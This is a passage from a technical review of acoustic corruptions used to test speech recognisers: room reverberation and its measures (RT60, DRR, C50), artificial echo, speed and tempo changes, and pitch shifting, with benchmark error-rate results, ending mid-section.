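A click carries too little energy to measure a room well, so engineers usually play a longer test sound through a loudspeaker and compute the response from the recording. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) describes a comparison in which long sine sweeps worked best and a professional loudspeaker gave a much more realistic response than a cheaper one. Noise in the room and the loudspeaker's own sound can end up in the measurement. A measured response also covers only one loudspeaker position and one microphone position in one room, so a tester can't change the amount of reverberation without altering the response artificially.

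Simulation gives the tester that control, most commonly through the image-source method, which treats each wall as a mirror. A reflection off a wall travels as far as sound would from a mirror image of the speaker behind that wall, so the program places an imaginary source there. It mirrors these images in the other walls to model second and later bounces. Each image adds one click to the response, delayed by the image's distance from the microphone divided by the speed of sound, and weakened by that distance and the bounces. Tay and colleagues built the rooms in WildASR this way, citing *Pyroomacoustics* (2017), a free simulation package.

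In a box-shaped room, the number of images grows with the cube of the number of bounces. A complete half-second response for a room of 5 × 4 × 3 metres needs about 350,000 images. Stopping after a few bounces saves time but removes most of the tail, and *Improving Reverberant Speech Training Using Diffuse Acoustic Simulation* (2019) argues that the method fails to model late reverberation. Real walls also scatter part of the sound in all directions, and *A study on more realistic room simulation for far-field keyword spotting* (2020) adds this scattering to its model. The basic simulation also omits the furniture found in real rooms.

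*Open-loop multi-channel inversion of room impulse response* (2011) compared an image-source response with a measured one and found a very close match, although the simulation ignored that walls and air absorb some frequencies more than others. But a recogniser can still make different errors on speech convolved with two similar-looking responses.

### Aligning, cutting and rescaling the response

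Two testers who use the same response can still produce different audio, partly because they may handle the delay before the direct sound differently. Convolution adds this delay to the start of the speech. If a tester then cuts the output to the length of the original recording, the end of the last word may go missing. The loss is 6 milliseconds for a speaker 2 metres away and 47 milliseconds at 16 metres, and a measured response may include a further delay from the equipment. Removing the delay requires finding the direct sound, which is usually the largest peak in the response, although a strong reflection can exceed it when the speaker faces away from the microphone.

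Cutting off the tail of a room's impulse response makes the reverberation milder than its label indicates. If the sound takes 1.6 seconds to decay by 60 dB and the tester keeps only the first half second of the response, the tail stops abruptly after falling by about 19 dB.

Convolution also changes the loudness and, like added noise, can clip the peaks. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (Goswami, 2026), which describes a corpus of reverberant audiobook speech, excluded impulse responses that caused clipping. Testers can instead rescale the output. When Goswami set 500 reverberant recordings to the same average level, Whisper small had a WER of 8.0%, compared with 7.7% on a larger set without this step. The margins of error overlap, so loudness probably mattered little there. It matters more when the tester also adds noise, because the SNR depends on whether the speech power is measured before or after convolution.

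### RT60, DRR and C50

Reverberation time (RT60), one of three measures that describe an impulse response, is the time that sound takes to decay by 60 dB. Background noise usually hides the last part of the decay, so engineers measure a shorter drop and extrapolate. Goswami fits a straight line to the decay between −5 and −35 dB and doubles the time of that 30 dB drop to get RT60.

For a simulated room, Sabine's formula estimates RT60 from the volume $V$ in cubic metres, the surface area $S$ in square metres and the average fraction of sound energy $\alpha$ that the surfaces absorb:

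$$\text{RT60} = \frac{0.161\, V}{S\, \alpha}$$

A room of 5 × 4 × 3 metres has a volume of 60 m³ and a surface area of 94 m². If its surfaces absorb a fifth of the sound that hits them, RT60 is 0.161 × 60 / (94 × 0.2), or about 0.51 seconds. The formula works best when absorption is low and sound spreads evenly through the room. It still gives about a tenth of a second when the surfaces absorb all sound ($\alpha = 1$), although such a room would have no reverberation.

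At an RT60 of 0.5 seconds, the reverberant tail drops by 12 dB in 100 milliseconds, about the length of a consonant. At 1.6 seconds, it drops by less than 4 dB in the same time, so each sound is still strong when the next one begins.

RT60 describes how fast the tail decays but not how strong it is compared with the direct sound. The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) measures that:

$$\text{DRR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{energy of the direct sound}}{\text{energy of everything after it}}$$

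The direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR) depends on where the direct sound is taken to end. Goswami uses a window of only 2.5 milliseconds around the first arrival, and some of the simulated responses have such a weak direct peak that their DRR is as low as −142 dB, a difference too large for a 16-bit recording to represent.

The clarity index, C50, draws the line 50 milliseconds after the direct sound:

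$$C_{50} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_{t \le 50\,\text{ms}} h^2(t)}{\sum_{t > 50\,\text{ms}} h^2(t)}$$

The 50-millisecond limit comes from human hearing. Listeners hear reflections that arrive within it as part of the direct sound, according to *Spatial Reverberation and Dereverberation using an Acoustic Multiple-Input Multiple-Output System* (2024). *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020), a review, reports that early reflections help both people and recognisers, while the late tail harms both. For music, acousticians use 80 milliseconds instead (*Room Acoustics (lecture notes)*, 2021).

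The same recording can seem heavily reverberant by DRR but clear by C50. In the 5 × 4 × 3 metre room, standard formulas put the DRR at about −10 dB for a microphone 2 metres from the speaker, which means the reflections carry about ten times as much energy as the direct sound. But most of that energy arrives within 50 milliseconds of the direct sound, so C50 is about +5 dB. If harder walls raised RT60 to 1.6 seconds, C50 would fall to about −2 dB.

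### How reverberation changes the features

A typical living room has an RT60 of 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, according to the review of far-field recognition, so energy from one speech sound spreads over dozens of later 25-millisecond frames. In a spectrogram, long tails appear where the clean recording was silent, as described in SpeechBrain's tutorial.

Reverberation does the most damage to weak consonants that follow a vowel. Suppose a 100-millisecond [f] follows a vowel and is 25 dB weaker. If the vowel's reverberant tail starts 5 dB below the vowel and RT60 is 0.5 seconds, the tail is still 8 dB stronger than the [f] when the [f] ends. At an RT60 of 1.6 seconds, it is 16 dB stronger. Reverberation barely affects an [f] at the start of a sentence, whereas noise at a fixed level would hide it anywhere in the sentence.

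Reverberation also carries the voiced sound of the preceding vowel into the brief silence that marks a [p], [t] or [k]. This may be why Goswami, who listened to eight of the recordings with the most errors, found "bat" recognised as "bad". Whisper also turned "sit" into "zit" and left out short unstressed words such as "the" and "to". Eight recordings are too few to establish which consonants are most affected.

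A standard correction for microphone differences doesn't work on rooms. A microphone's response is usually much shorter than a frame, so its effect on the STFT is to multiply each frequency $k$ by a fixed factor $H(k)$, which becomes a constant shift in the log values:

$$\log |Y(t,k)|^2 = \log |X(t,k)|^2 + \log |H(k)|^2$$

If the recogniser averages the log values for each frequency over the whole recording and subtracts that average from every frame, the last term disappears. This leaves the speech minus its own average, whichever microphone recorded it.

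A long response reaches back across many frames, and the microphone picks up a sum:

$$Y(t,k) \approx \sum_{l=0}^{L} H_l(k)\, X(t-l,k)$$

With a new frame every 10 milliseconds and an RT60 of half a second, $L$ is about 50. The reverberation in each frame depends on what the person said over the previous half second, so subtracting a constant cannot remove it. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network-based Inverse Filtering Approach for Speech De-reverberation* (2020) notes that many methods for removing reverberation nevertheless assume a room response shorter than the frame. Lengthening the frame would restore the simple multiplication, as *Speech enhancement with frequency domain auto-regressive modeling* (2023) explains, but a frame longer than 400 milliseconds would contain several speech sounds.

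### Which measure best predicts errors

Tests most often label severity by RT60, but moving the speaker within a room changes recognition accuracy while hardly changing RT60. *HOMULA-RIR* (2024), a set of measured room impulse responses, includes a room where C50 falls from 2.5 dB in the front row to −6.8 dB at the back.

Parada, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *A single-channel non-intrusive C50 estimator correlated with speech recognition performance*, developed a way to estimate C50 from reverberant speech alone. According to Gamper (2020), in *Blind C50 estimation*, they found a high correlation between C50 and errors in recognising individual speech sounds. An earlier study, *Reverberant speech recognition exploiting clarity index estimation* (2015), used C50 estimates to choose among acoustic models trained for different amounts of reverberation. This method beat the best comparable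 baseline on the REVERB test set.

Gamper, Emmanouilidou and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest test in *Predicting word error rate for reverberant speech*. They convolved LibriSpeech recordings with 15,167 impulse responses measured in spaces including ordinary rooms and concert halls, then ran four recognisers on the reverberant speech. They compared 15 acoustic measures as predictors of word error rate (WER), and C50, a measure of clarity, and its close relatives did best. The correlation between C50 and WER averaged 0.78 in magnitude, with more errors at lower clarity.

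A correlation of 0.78 leaves about 40% of the variation in WER unexplained, and predictions from C50 alone were typically off by about 20 percentage points for a single recording. Part of the unexplained variation must come from the sentences, since some are harder than others in any room. The relationship is also curved, so equal steps in C50 don't add equal numbers of errors. WER stays near its clean value when C50 is high, rises steeply as C50 falls through the middle of its range, and levels off near 100%.

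Training data also makes a large difference. The better of the two recogniser designs, when trained only on clean recordings, had a WER of 8.7% on clean speech and 56.2% on reverberant speech. When Gamper and colleagues added reverberation to half of the training data, the figures were 9.3% and 35.2%. But they drew the room responses for training and testing from the same collection, so the improvement might be smaller in unfamiliar rooms.

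The study did not include noise, and its recognisers are now old. C50 still has the best supporting evidence, and testers should at least report it alongside RT60.

### Severity ladders

Most current tests nevertheless set severity by RT60:

| Test | What varies | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, simulated rooms | RT60 | 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds |
| Shah and colleagues, measured rooms | SRMR | 9.1, 7.1, 4.1 and 1.8 |
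| Tay and colleagues, reverberation | RT60 | 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds |
| Tay and colleagues, far-field | Distance at fixed RT60 | 4, 8 and 16 metres |

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) uses RT60 levels of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 seconds. The longest RT60 in each of these sets is well above that of a typical living room. For the 5 × 4 × 3 metre room to reach 1.6 seconds, its surfaces would have to absorb only about 6% of the sound, as hard tiles might.

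Each reverberation level in SRB is an average over a group of room impulse responses, from which Shah and colleagues picked one at random for each recording. They estimated the RT60 of the simulated rooms with Sabine's formula, which ignores the positions of the speaker and microphone. The top two levels may therefore differ little in practice. On a scale where higher means worse quality, they scored 64.3 and 64.7 with DNSMOS, and both scored 78.0 with PESQ.

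The severity levels for measured rooms are based on the speech-to-reverberation modulation energy ratio (SRMR). This compares the energy in slow rises and falls in loudness, which come largely from syllables, with the energy in faster ones, which reverberation strengthens, so a lower score means more reverberation. Unlike the simulated levels, the measured levels get steadily worse on DNSMOS, from 34 to 87. But an SRMR of 4.1 does not correspond to a particular RT60, so "severity 3" means something different for measured and simulated rooms.

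A far-field test varies the distance between source and microphone but keeps the room the same. Each time the distance doubles, the direct sound weakens by 6 dB while the late tail stays at about the same level, so DRR falls by about 6 dB. Tay and colleagues' three distances, 4, 8 and 16 metres, therefore span about 12 dB of DRR. Even 4 metres is far by this measure. In a hall of 20 × 10 × 4 metres with an RT60 of 0.8 seconds, the reflections are as strong as the direct sound at 1.8 metres, and the three distances would give DRRs of about −7, −13 and −19 dB.

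Other ways of setting severity alter the response itself. SpeechBrain stretches or compresses it in time, which also moves the early reflections, as if the room had changed size. Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, leave the first 50 milliseconds untouched and multiply the rest by a gain $g$. This lowers C50 by $20 \log_{10} g$, so a gain of 3.2 turns a C50 of 5 dB into −5 dB. They tested speech enhancement models at 13 C50 levels from −5 to 25 dB. The same procedure would suit recognisers, since it adjusts the part of the response that harms recognition and keeps everything else constant. Its weakness is that strongly boosting the tail creates a jump in level at 50 milliseconds that doesn't occur in real rooms.

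### Artificial echo

SRB groups echo with room reverberation under "spatial acoustics", but the two are quite different corruptions. Its echo is one delayed copy of the speech, roughly 10 dB weaker than the original but just as clear, with no dense tail.

The four levels use delays of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. Sound travels about 43 metres in the shortest delay and 343 in the longest, so the effect resembles a stadium or a faulty phone line more than a living room. Delay is also a doubtful measure of severity. The copy has the same strength at every level and always arrives after the 50-millisecond limit, so C50 is about 10 dB throughout. By DNSMOS, the longest delay is even slightly less harmful than the shortest, at 35 against 39. With a one-second delay, much of the copy may fall into pauses, where a recogniser could transcribe the words a second time, whereas the words in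 a reverberant tail are rarely clear enough for this.

### How much error reverberation causes

The most careful recent measurement covers a small recogniser in mostly mild rooms. Goswami convolved about 5,200 LibriSpeech recordings with some 5,000 simulated room responses, whose median RT60 is 0.36 seconds, and ran Whisper small on 1,500 clean recordings and one reverberant version of each. WER rose from 5.20% to 7.70%, an increase of 2.50 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.06 to 2.98 estimated by resampling the 1,500 pairs 2,000 times.

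WER varied widely around the average. It was about 6% in rooms with an RT60 of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. Most recordings with WERs above 50% had both an RT60 over 0.8 seconds and a DRR below −5 dB. WER was close to the clean figure when the DRR was above 10 dB. Goswami also added white noise at 10 to 15 dB to 500 reverberant recordings, and WER rose to 31%. Goswami didn't test the same noise without reverberation, so the result doesn't show whether the two corruptions make each other worse.

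*Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) reports that reverberation raises word error rate (WER) by 2.31 to 15.50 points across five sizes of Whisper, but the clean WERs of 29% to 55% are implausibly high for audiobooks.

Moderate reverberation barely raises the word error rate (WER) of some newer recognisers. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on sentences that people in the United States had recorded on mobile devices. At an RT60 of 1.0 second, WER rose from 4.7% to 5.0% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which has a language model as its decoder, from 7.8% to 8.4% for Whisper large-v3, and from 32.2% to 35.0% for wav2vec 2.0. Noise at 0 dB raised the WER of the first two more, to 7.4% and 12.1%.

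Tay and colleagues found much larger increases. The table gives the average increase for seven recognisers over all severity levels, in WER points for English and CER points for the other languages.

| Language | Reverberation, read | Reverberation, conversation | Far-field, read | Far-field, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.3 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 5.2 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
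| Japanese | 10.4 | 25.5 | 8.4 | 13.9 |
| Korean | 9.6 | 27.0 | 13.2 | 20.6 |

Reverberation did more than twice as much harm to conversation as to reading in every language. People speak less distinctly in conversation, and error rates there were already higher before any reverberation. The exception to this pattern is far-field English, where reading appears to suffer more. The results for individual recognisers on read speech explain why:

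| Recogniser | English, clean (%) | English, reverberation (%) | English, far-field (%) | Korean, clean (%) | Korean, reverberation (%) | Korean, far-field (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 71.0 | 6.5 | 30.8 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.8 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 44.1 | 57.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Scribe V1 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 9.9 | 10.6 |
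| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.8 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Nova 2, a commercial system from Deepgram, accounts for most of the average far-field rise in English. Excluding it reduces the far-field rise from 11.7 points to 2.8 and the reverberation rise from 5.3 to 2.1. In Korean, Nova 2 and Qwen2-Audio together produce most of the increase. For the other five systems, reverberation on read speech is a fairly minor problem in both languages. Averages over recordings can also mislead. In Tay and colleagues' sweep of Qwen2-Audio, the worst recordings deteriorated faster than the mean.

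In SRB, Whisper large-v2, Parakeet RNN-T and Canary had similar English NWERD scores on environmental noise, but their scores on spatial acoustics, which covers reverberation and echo, were 4.5, 11.8 and 15.3. Wav2vec 2.0 large scored 37.3. Shah and colleagues trace Canary's weakness to echo and measured rooms in particular, and suggest that Whisper was trained on recordings from more varied places. In Spanish, Whisper scored 5.5, only slightly worse than in English, while Canary scored 36.3.

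## Speed and tempo change

Speed and tempo changes alter the timing of a recording, whereas noise and reverberation add sound to it. A speed change plays the recording faster or slower, which also makes the voice higher or lower. A tempo change alters the duration without changing the frequencies. At a factor of 2, both turn a 4-second sentence into a 2-second one, but the recogniser receives quite different features from each.

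### Speed change by resampling

A speed change by a factor $a$ turns the recording $x(t)$ into

$$y(t) = x(at)$$

A recording of $T$ seconds played at $a$ times its original speed lasts $T/a$ seconds, and a tone at frequency $f$ moves to $af$. The pitch rises by $12 \log_2 a$ semitones (a semitone is the step between neighbouring piano keys), so a factor of 1.25 raises it by 3.9 semitones.

To speed up a recording by a factor of 1.25, a program reads the waveform at positions 0, 1.25, 2.5 and so on, estimates the values between existing samples, and plays the result at the original sampling rate. At 16 kHz, a 4-second recording shrinks from 64,000 samples to 51,200. The program must first filter out any frequencies that would end up above 8,000 Hz, the limit for 16 kHz audio, because they would otherwise reappear as false lower frequencies. At 2×, this filter removes everything originally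 above 4,000 Hz, as resampling to 8 kHz would.

Slowing speech down lowers its frequencies without removing any, which leaves the top of the spectrum empty. At 0.5× speed, all the speech is below 4,000 Hz. About a quarter of the mel filters lie above that, so about 20 of the 80 rows in a log-mel spectrogram are nearly empty.

The table shows how each of the eight speed factors in SRB changes a 4-second recording. The durations and frame counts also apply to tempo changes, but the last two columns don't.

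| Factor | Duration (s) | Frames | Pitch (semitones) | Effect on the band up to 8,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 800 | −12.0 | Empty above 4,000 Hz |
| 0.625 | 6.4 | 640 | −8.1 | Empty above 5,000 Hz |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 533 | −5.0 | Empty above 6,000 Hz |
| 0.875 | 4.6 | 457 | −2.3 | Empty above 7,000 Hz |
| 1.25 | 3.2 | 320 | +3.9 | Loses speech above 6,400 Hz |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 267 | +7.0 | Loses speech above 5,333 Hz |
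| 1.75 | 2.3 | 229 | +9.7 | Loses speech above 4,571 Hz |
| 2 | 2.0 | 200 | +12.0 | Loses speech above 4,000 Hz |

Formants and the hiss of consonants shift along with the pitch. The "sh" in "ship" is strongest at around 3,000 Hz. At 2× speed that peak moves to 6,000 Hz, which is typical of [s], so a recogniser could transcribe "ship" as "sip".

### Changing tempo without changing pitch

A program has to leave out small pieces of sound to shorten speech without shifting its frequencies, and repeat some to lengthen it. The two standard methods are waveform-similarity overlap-add (WSOLA), which copies pieces of the waveform, and the phase vocoder, which works on the spectrum.

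With pieces of 30 milliseconds that overlap by half, WSOLA works like this:

1. Copy the first 30 milliseconds of the input to the output.
2. Move 15 milliseconds along the output and $15a$ milliseconds along the input. At 1.5×, the input step is 22.5 milliseconds.
3. Search a few milliseconds either side of that input position for the piece that best matches the natural continuation of the previous piece.
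4. Fade the new piece in as the previous one fades out, then return to step 2.

The search keeps the cycles of the voice in step. A voice at 120 Hz repeats every 8.3 milliseconds, and two overlapping pieces that are half a cycle apart would partly cancel. If $H$ is the output step in samples and the previous piece started at input sample $s_{k-1}$, the program can choose the shift $\delta$ for piece $k$, within a limit $\Delta$, that gives the largest correlation:

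$$\delta_k = \arg\max_{|\delta| \le \Delta} \sum_n x[s_{k-1} + H + n]\; x[akH + \delta + n]$$

This works well for vowels, whose cycles are nearly identical, and less well for short, sharp sounds. At 0.5×, successive pieces start 7.5 milliseconds apart in the input, so the burst that releases a [t] can appear in four of them. The output then repeats the burst about every 7.5 milliseconds, and the consonant sounds doubled. At 2×, the pieces barely overlap in the input, so a burst at the edge of one can fade out almost completely.

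The phase vocoder starts from the STFT, which gives each frequency in each frame a strength and a phase (its position within its cycle):

1. Compare the phases in successive frames to find the exact frequency of each component.
2. Place the frames closer together to speed up the speech, or farther apart to slow it down.
3. Reset the phases so that each component continues smoothly across the new spacing.
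4. Convert the frames back to waveforms and add them where they overlap.

If the new spacing is $H_s$ samples and the component in frequency band $k$ advances by $\omega_t(k)$ per sample, step 3 sets the new phase to

$$\phi_t(k) = \phi_{t-1}(k) + H_s\, \omega_t(k)$$

In a natural voice, the harmonics line up each time the vocal folds close. The phase vocoder adjusts each frequency separately, so the harmonics drift out of line and the voice sounds hollow or distant. It also smears consonants, because it spreads a short burst over a whole frame. In librosa, a widely used Python audio library, the default frame has 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds at 16 kHz, which is longer than most consonants. Log-mel features discard phase, so the hollow sound probably affects a recogniser less than a listener, but the features still contain the smearing.

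Shah and colleagues changed speed with torchaudio's resampling and tempo with SoX, a free audio program whose tempo effect is a form of WSOLA. They had SoX cut the audio into 30-millisecond pieces, well below its default of 82 milliseconds. Shorter pieces repeat less of each consonant but contain fewer cycles of the voice for WSOLA to match.

Speed changes shift the frequencies, but comparing them with tempo changes at the same factor doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of pitch, because tempo changes add artefacts of their own.

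### Conflicting names

Papers often use one name for both speed change and tempo change. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti, in *ASR Systems Under Acoustic Challenges*, say their "time stretch" leaves pitch unchanged, but their formula, $x(a \cdot t)$, is a speed change. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* sets the strength of its "time stretch" by a "speed factor". Tran and colleagues' "speed variation" is a tempo change. Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, a set of recorded discussions about research papers, say only that they made the speech 1.5 times faster, which could mean either. Yang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *PolySpeech-100*, a test of spoken-language comprehension, state that their change affects both tempo and pitch.

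Anyone with the audio can check how the tester changed the speed by measuring the average F0 before and after. If F0 rose by the same factor as the speed, the tester resampled the recording.

### Fewer frames for each sound

A 100-millisecond consonant covers 10 frames at normal speed, 8 at 1.25× and 5 at 2×. Speeding it up also makes its spectrum change more from one frame to the next, and at 2× a 25-millisecond frame mixes sounds from 50 milliseconds of the original speech.

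Recognisers then reduce the number of frames further to save computation. Whisper's encoder halves the frame rate to 50 steps a second. FastConformer, which Katkov and colleagues also tested, reduces the original frame rate eightfold, so each step covers 80 milliseconds. Speech at five syllables a second then has two and a half steps per syllable at normal speed, but only one and a quarter at 2×.

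Speeding up speech limits the length of the transcript a CTC model can produce, because the model outputs at most one token per step and shorter audio has fewer steps. With 80-millisecond steps, a 4-second sentence has 50 steps at normal speed and 25 at 2×. If the transcript needs 30 tokens, the model can't produce it at 2×, however clear the audio is. Transducers and encoder-decoder models don't have this limit, since they can output several tokens for the same stretch of audio.

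Slowing speech down lengthens the recording. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so at 0.5× speed, a recording originally longer than 15 seconds no longer fits in one window. The program must then split it, possibly in the middle of a word.

### Severity ladders and natural speaking rates

The size of the change varies widely between tests, from at most 12% in tempo in *DHAuDS*, a benchmark for sound classification (Shao, Liao and colleagues, 2025), to a factor of up to 4 in both directions in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel).

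| Test | Operation | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Speed and tempo, separately | 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2; 0.875, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Speed | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Jin and colleagues | Speed or tempo | 1.5 |
| Shao and colleagues | Tempo | Random, 4–6% or 8–12% in either direction |
| Tran and colleagues | Tempo | Random, with a spread of 1.05 to 1.3 |
| Adolfi and colleagues | Tempo | 0.25 to 4 |

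The values from Tran and colleagues describe the spread of a random tempo factor, not fixed speeds. For each recording, they drew a number $u$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\ln \sigma$, then used the factor $e^u$. At the top level, where $\sigma = 1.3$, about two thirds of the factors fall between 0.77 and 1.3, and about one in seven changes the tempo by less than 5%. This makes it a considerably milder test than a fixed factor of 1.3 would be.

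They also cut or padded each result to its original length. Cutting does little harm to the held vowels in one of their datasets, but at 0.77× speed it would remove about the last quarter of a sentence, making its transcript incorrect. Shao and colleagues avoided this by leaving out the slower versions of their one-second spoken commands.

In SRB, the same severity level can change speech by different amounts depending on whether it is sped up or slowed down. Level 1 shortens the speech by 20% or lengthens it by 14%. The two directions match only at level 4, which uses double and half speed. On the DNSMOS scale of estimated quality, where higher means worse, a speed change to 0.5× scores 67 and a tempo change to 0.5× scores 35. At 2× the scores are close, at 64 and 58. PESQ gives almost every level about the same poor score because the altered speech no longer lines up with the original.

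Natural speaking rates vary much less than the speeds in these severity ladders. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) measured rates between 4.8 and 6.4 syllables a second across its speakers, about 14% either side of the midpoint. Speeding up the midpoint by a factor of 1.25 gives 7 syllables a second, which is faster than any of those speakers, and doubling it gives over 11.

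Training data also covers only small changes. Since 2015, developers have often trained recognisers on three versions of each recording, at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times the original speed. These are true speed changes, so they also shift the pitch by just under 2 semitones. A test at 0.9× or 1.1× therefore uses speeds that such a recogniser was trained on, while even the mildest levels in SRB are slightly outside its training range.

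When people talk faster, they shorten vowels and pauses more than consonants, and they slur their words. Software shortens everything equally and leaves the pronunciation unchanged, so a speed test may miss much of what makes naturally fast speech difficult.

### Errors on fast and slow speech

Jin and colleagues found large increases in WER at 1.5×:

| Recogniser | Australian, normal (%) | Australian, 1.5× (%) | Indian, normal (%) | Indian, 1.5× (%) | Chinese, normal (%) | Chinese, 1.5× (%) |
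|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper API | 18.2 | 26.0 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| Phi-4 | 8.6 | 20.8 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 23.0 |
| CrisperWhisper | 5.1 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 17.1 | 4.4 | 22.2 |

CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper adapted to transcribe every "um" and false start, is by far the best of the three recognisers at normal speed but has no clear advantage at 1.5×. Part of its lead comes from the reference transcripts, which people made by correcting CrisperWhisper's own output. Any mistakes they overlooked would count in its favour at normal speed. The test also used only one speaker for each accent. Still, speeding up the speech made all three recognisers much worse on all three voices, and it caused more errors than adding white noise in 13 of 15 comparisons.

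These results are hard to reconcile with george.mand.is' *OpenAI Charges by the Minute, So Make the Minutes Shorter* (2025), which recommends speeding up audio by a factor of 2 or 3 to cut transcription costs and reports almost no loss of quality. Its method changes the tempo but preserves the pitch, which may explain part of the difference. Someone who only wants the gist of a talk may also overlook errors that a count of incorrect words would reveal.

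For the special effects in SRB, which include speed, tempo and pitch changes as well as others such as chorus and tremolo, the English NWERD was 2.8 for Whisper large-v2, 6.4 for Parakeet RNN-T, 15.0 for Canary and 24.1 for wav2vec 2.0 large. Shah and colleagues traced Canary's poor score partly to speed changes. They also note that Whisper's developers didn't train it on artificially sped-up or slowed-down audio, but suggest its training data included films and music with similar effects.

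Whether fast or slow speech is harder depends on the recogniser. Katkov and colleagues tested seven recognisers on about 13,000 short recordings in each of English, Italian and German. In all three languages, a Conformer transducer did better on sped-up audio and Whisper large-v3 on slowed-down audio. Errors increased even at 0.9× and 1.1× speed. The Whisper models, especially the smaller ones, tended to repeat phrases, which raised their word error rate.

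Adolfi and colleagues tested older recognisers over a much wider range of speeds and found that speeding up speech hurt recognition more than slowing it down by the same factor. This makes sense at the extremes, since a 100-millisecond consonant played at 4× speed spans fewer than three frames.

Slightly slowing speech down and slightly speeding it up are about equally harmful. Yang and colleagues had four speech models answer multiple-choice questions about spoken passages in major languages, Chinese dialects and less common languages. Averaged over the models and the three language groups, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points at 0.8× speed and 2.9 points at 1.2×. The largest drop was 8.8 points, for Fun-Audio-Chat on sped-up dialects. In the less common languages, some models scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

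Natural speech shows a similar pattern, though less reliably. In *Voice of India* (2026), a benchmark of Indian languages, the recogniser Indic Conformer had a WER of 24.8% at moderate speaking rates, 27.6% on slow speech and 27.5% on very fast speech. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, the two fastest speakers had the most recognition errors, but one of them also articulated loosely. The speaker with the fewest errors was faster than the midpoint of the group, and the slowest speaker was also recognised well.

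A change of speed can reduce errors if the original was unusually fast or slow. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) found that Whisper made fewer mistakes on easily confused words when a synthetic voice spoke more slowly, although the differences between versions were within 3 points. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) describes a program that speeds up some parts of a recording more than others, by about 1.3 times on average. On English read by Japanese speakers, wav2vec 2.0 had a lower WER on the adjusted recordings than on the originals or on speech sped up evenly by the same average factor. But the program uses wav2vec 2.0 to choose the speeds, so another recogniser might not benefit.

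### How listeners cope with compressed speech

People understand speech at 0.9× and 1.1× perfectly well, as Katkov and colleagues point out, so errors at these levels are due to the recogniser. Adolfi and colleagues review earlier experiments in which listeners could follow some speech even at three or four times its normal speed, but understood less as the factor grew. Both listeners and the recognisers do worse on compressed speech than on stretched speech. SRB's top level of 2× therefore needs the same check with human listeners as heavy noise.

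Inserting silences into compressed speech helps people understand it, but it did not help the recognisers. Listeners have trouble understanding speech compressed to a third of its length, so that each 250 milliseconds becomes 83. Inserting 167 milliseconds of silence after each piece restores the sentence to its original length, and listeners then understand far more of it, although the speech within each piece is as fast as before. When Adolfi and colleagues gave compressed speech with inserted silences to their recognisers, the errors only increased as the silences grew longer.

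One proposed explanation is that human hearing depends on internal rhythms, or on processing sound over short and long stretches at once, and that recognisers would need a different architecture to do the same. A simpler one is that the recognisers' training data contained no speech with several silences a second. Training a recogniser on such speech would help to tell the two apart.

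## Pitch shift

A pitch shift multiplies every frequency in a recording by the same factor and leaves the duration alone. A speed change combines it with a tempo change: playing speech twice as fast has the same effect as doubling its tempo and then raising it by an octave. Testers usually give the size of a shift in semitones. A shift of $n$ semitones multiplies the frequencies by

$$r = 2^{n/12}$$

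so 3 semitones, a quarter of an octave, is a factor of 1.19, and 12 semitones is a factor of 2.

### Stretching and resampling

The usual method is a tempo change followed by a speed change. To raise a 4-second recording by 3 semitones, a program

1. stretches it to 4.76 seconds, typically with a phase vocoder, which leaves the frequencies where they were;
2. resamples the result so that it plays 1.19 times faster, which restores the 4-second duration and raises every frequency by 19%.

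To lower the pitch, the program shortens the recording and then slows it down. Shah and colleagues used torchaudio's version of this method, and Tran and colleagues used librosa's. The output contains the phase vocoder's artefacts, including smeared consonants, as well as the pitch shift.

Taken literally, the formula in Katkov and colleagues adds a fixed number of hertz to every frequency, which is a different operation from pitch shifting. Harmonics at 120, 240 and 360 Hz would become 143, 263 and 383 Hz. The upper two would no longer be multiples of the lowest, and the voice would sound metallic. The surrounding text describes an ordinary pitch shift, so the formula is probably a slip.

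### The formants move too

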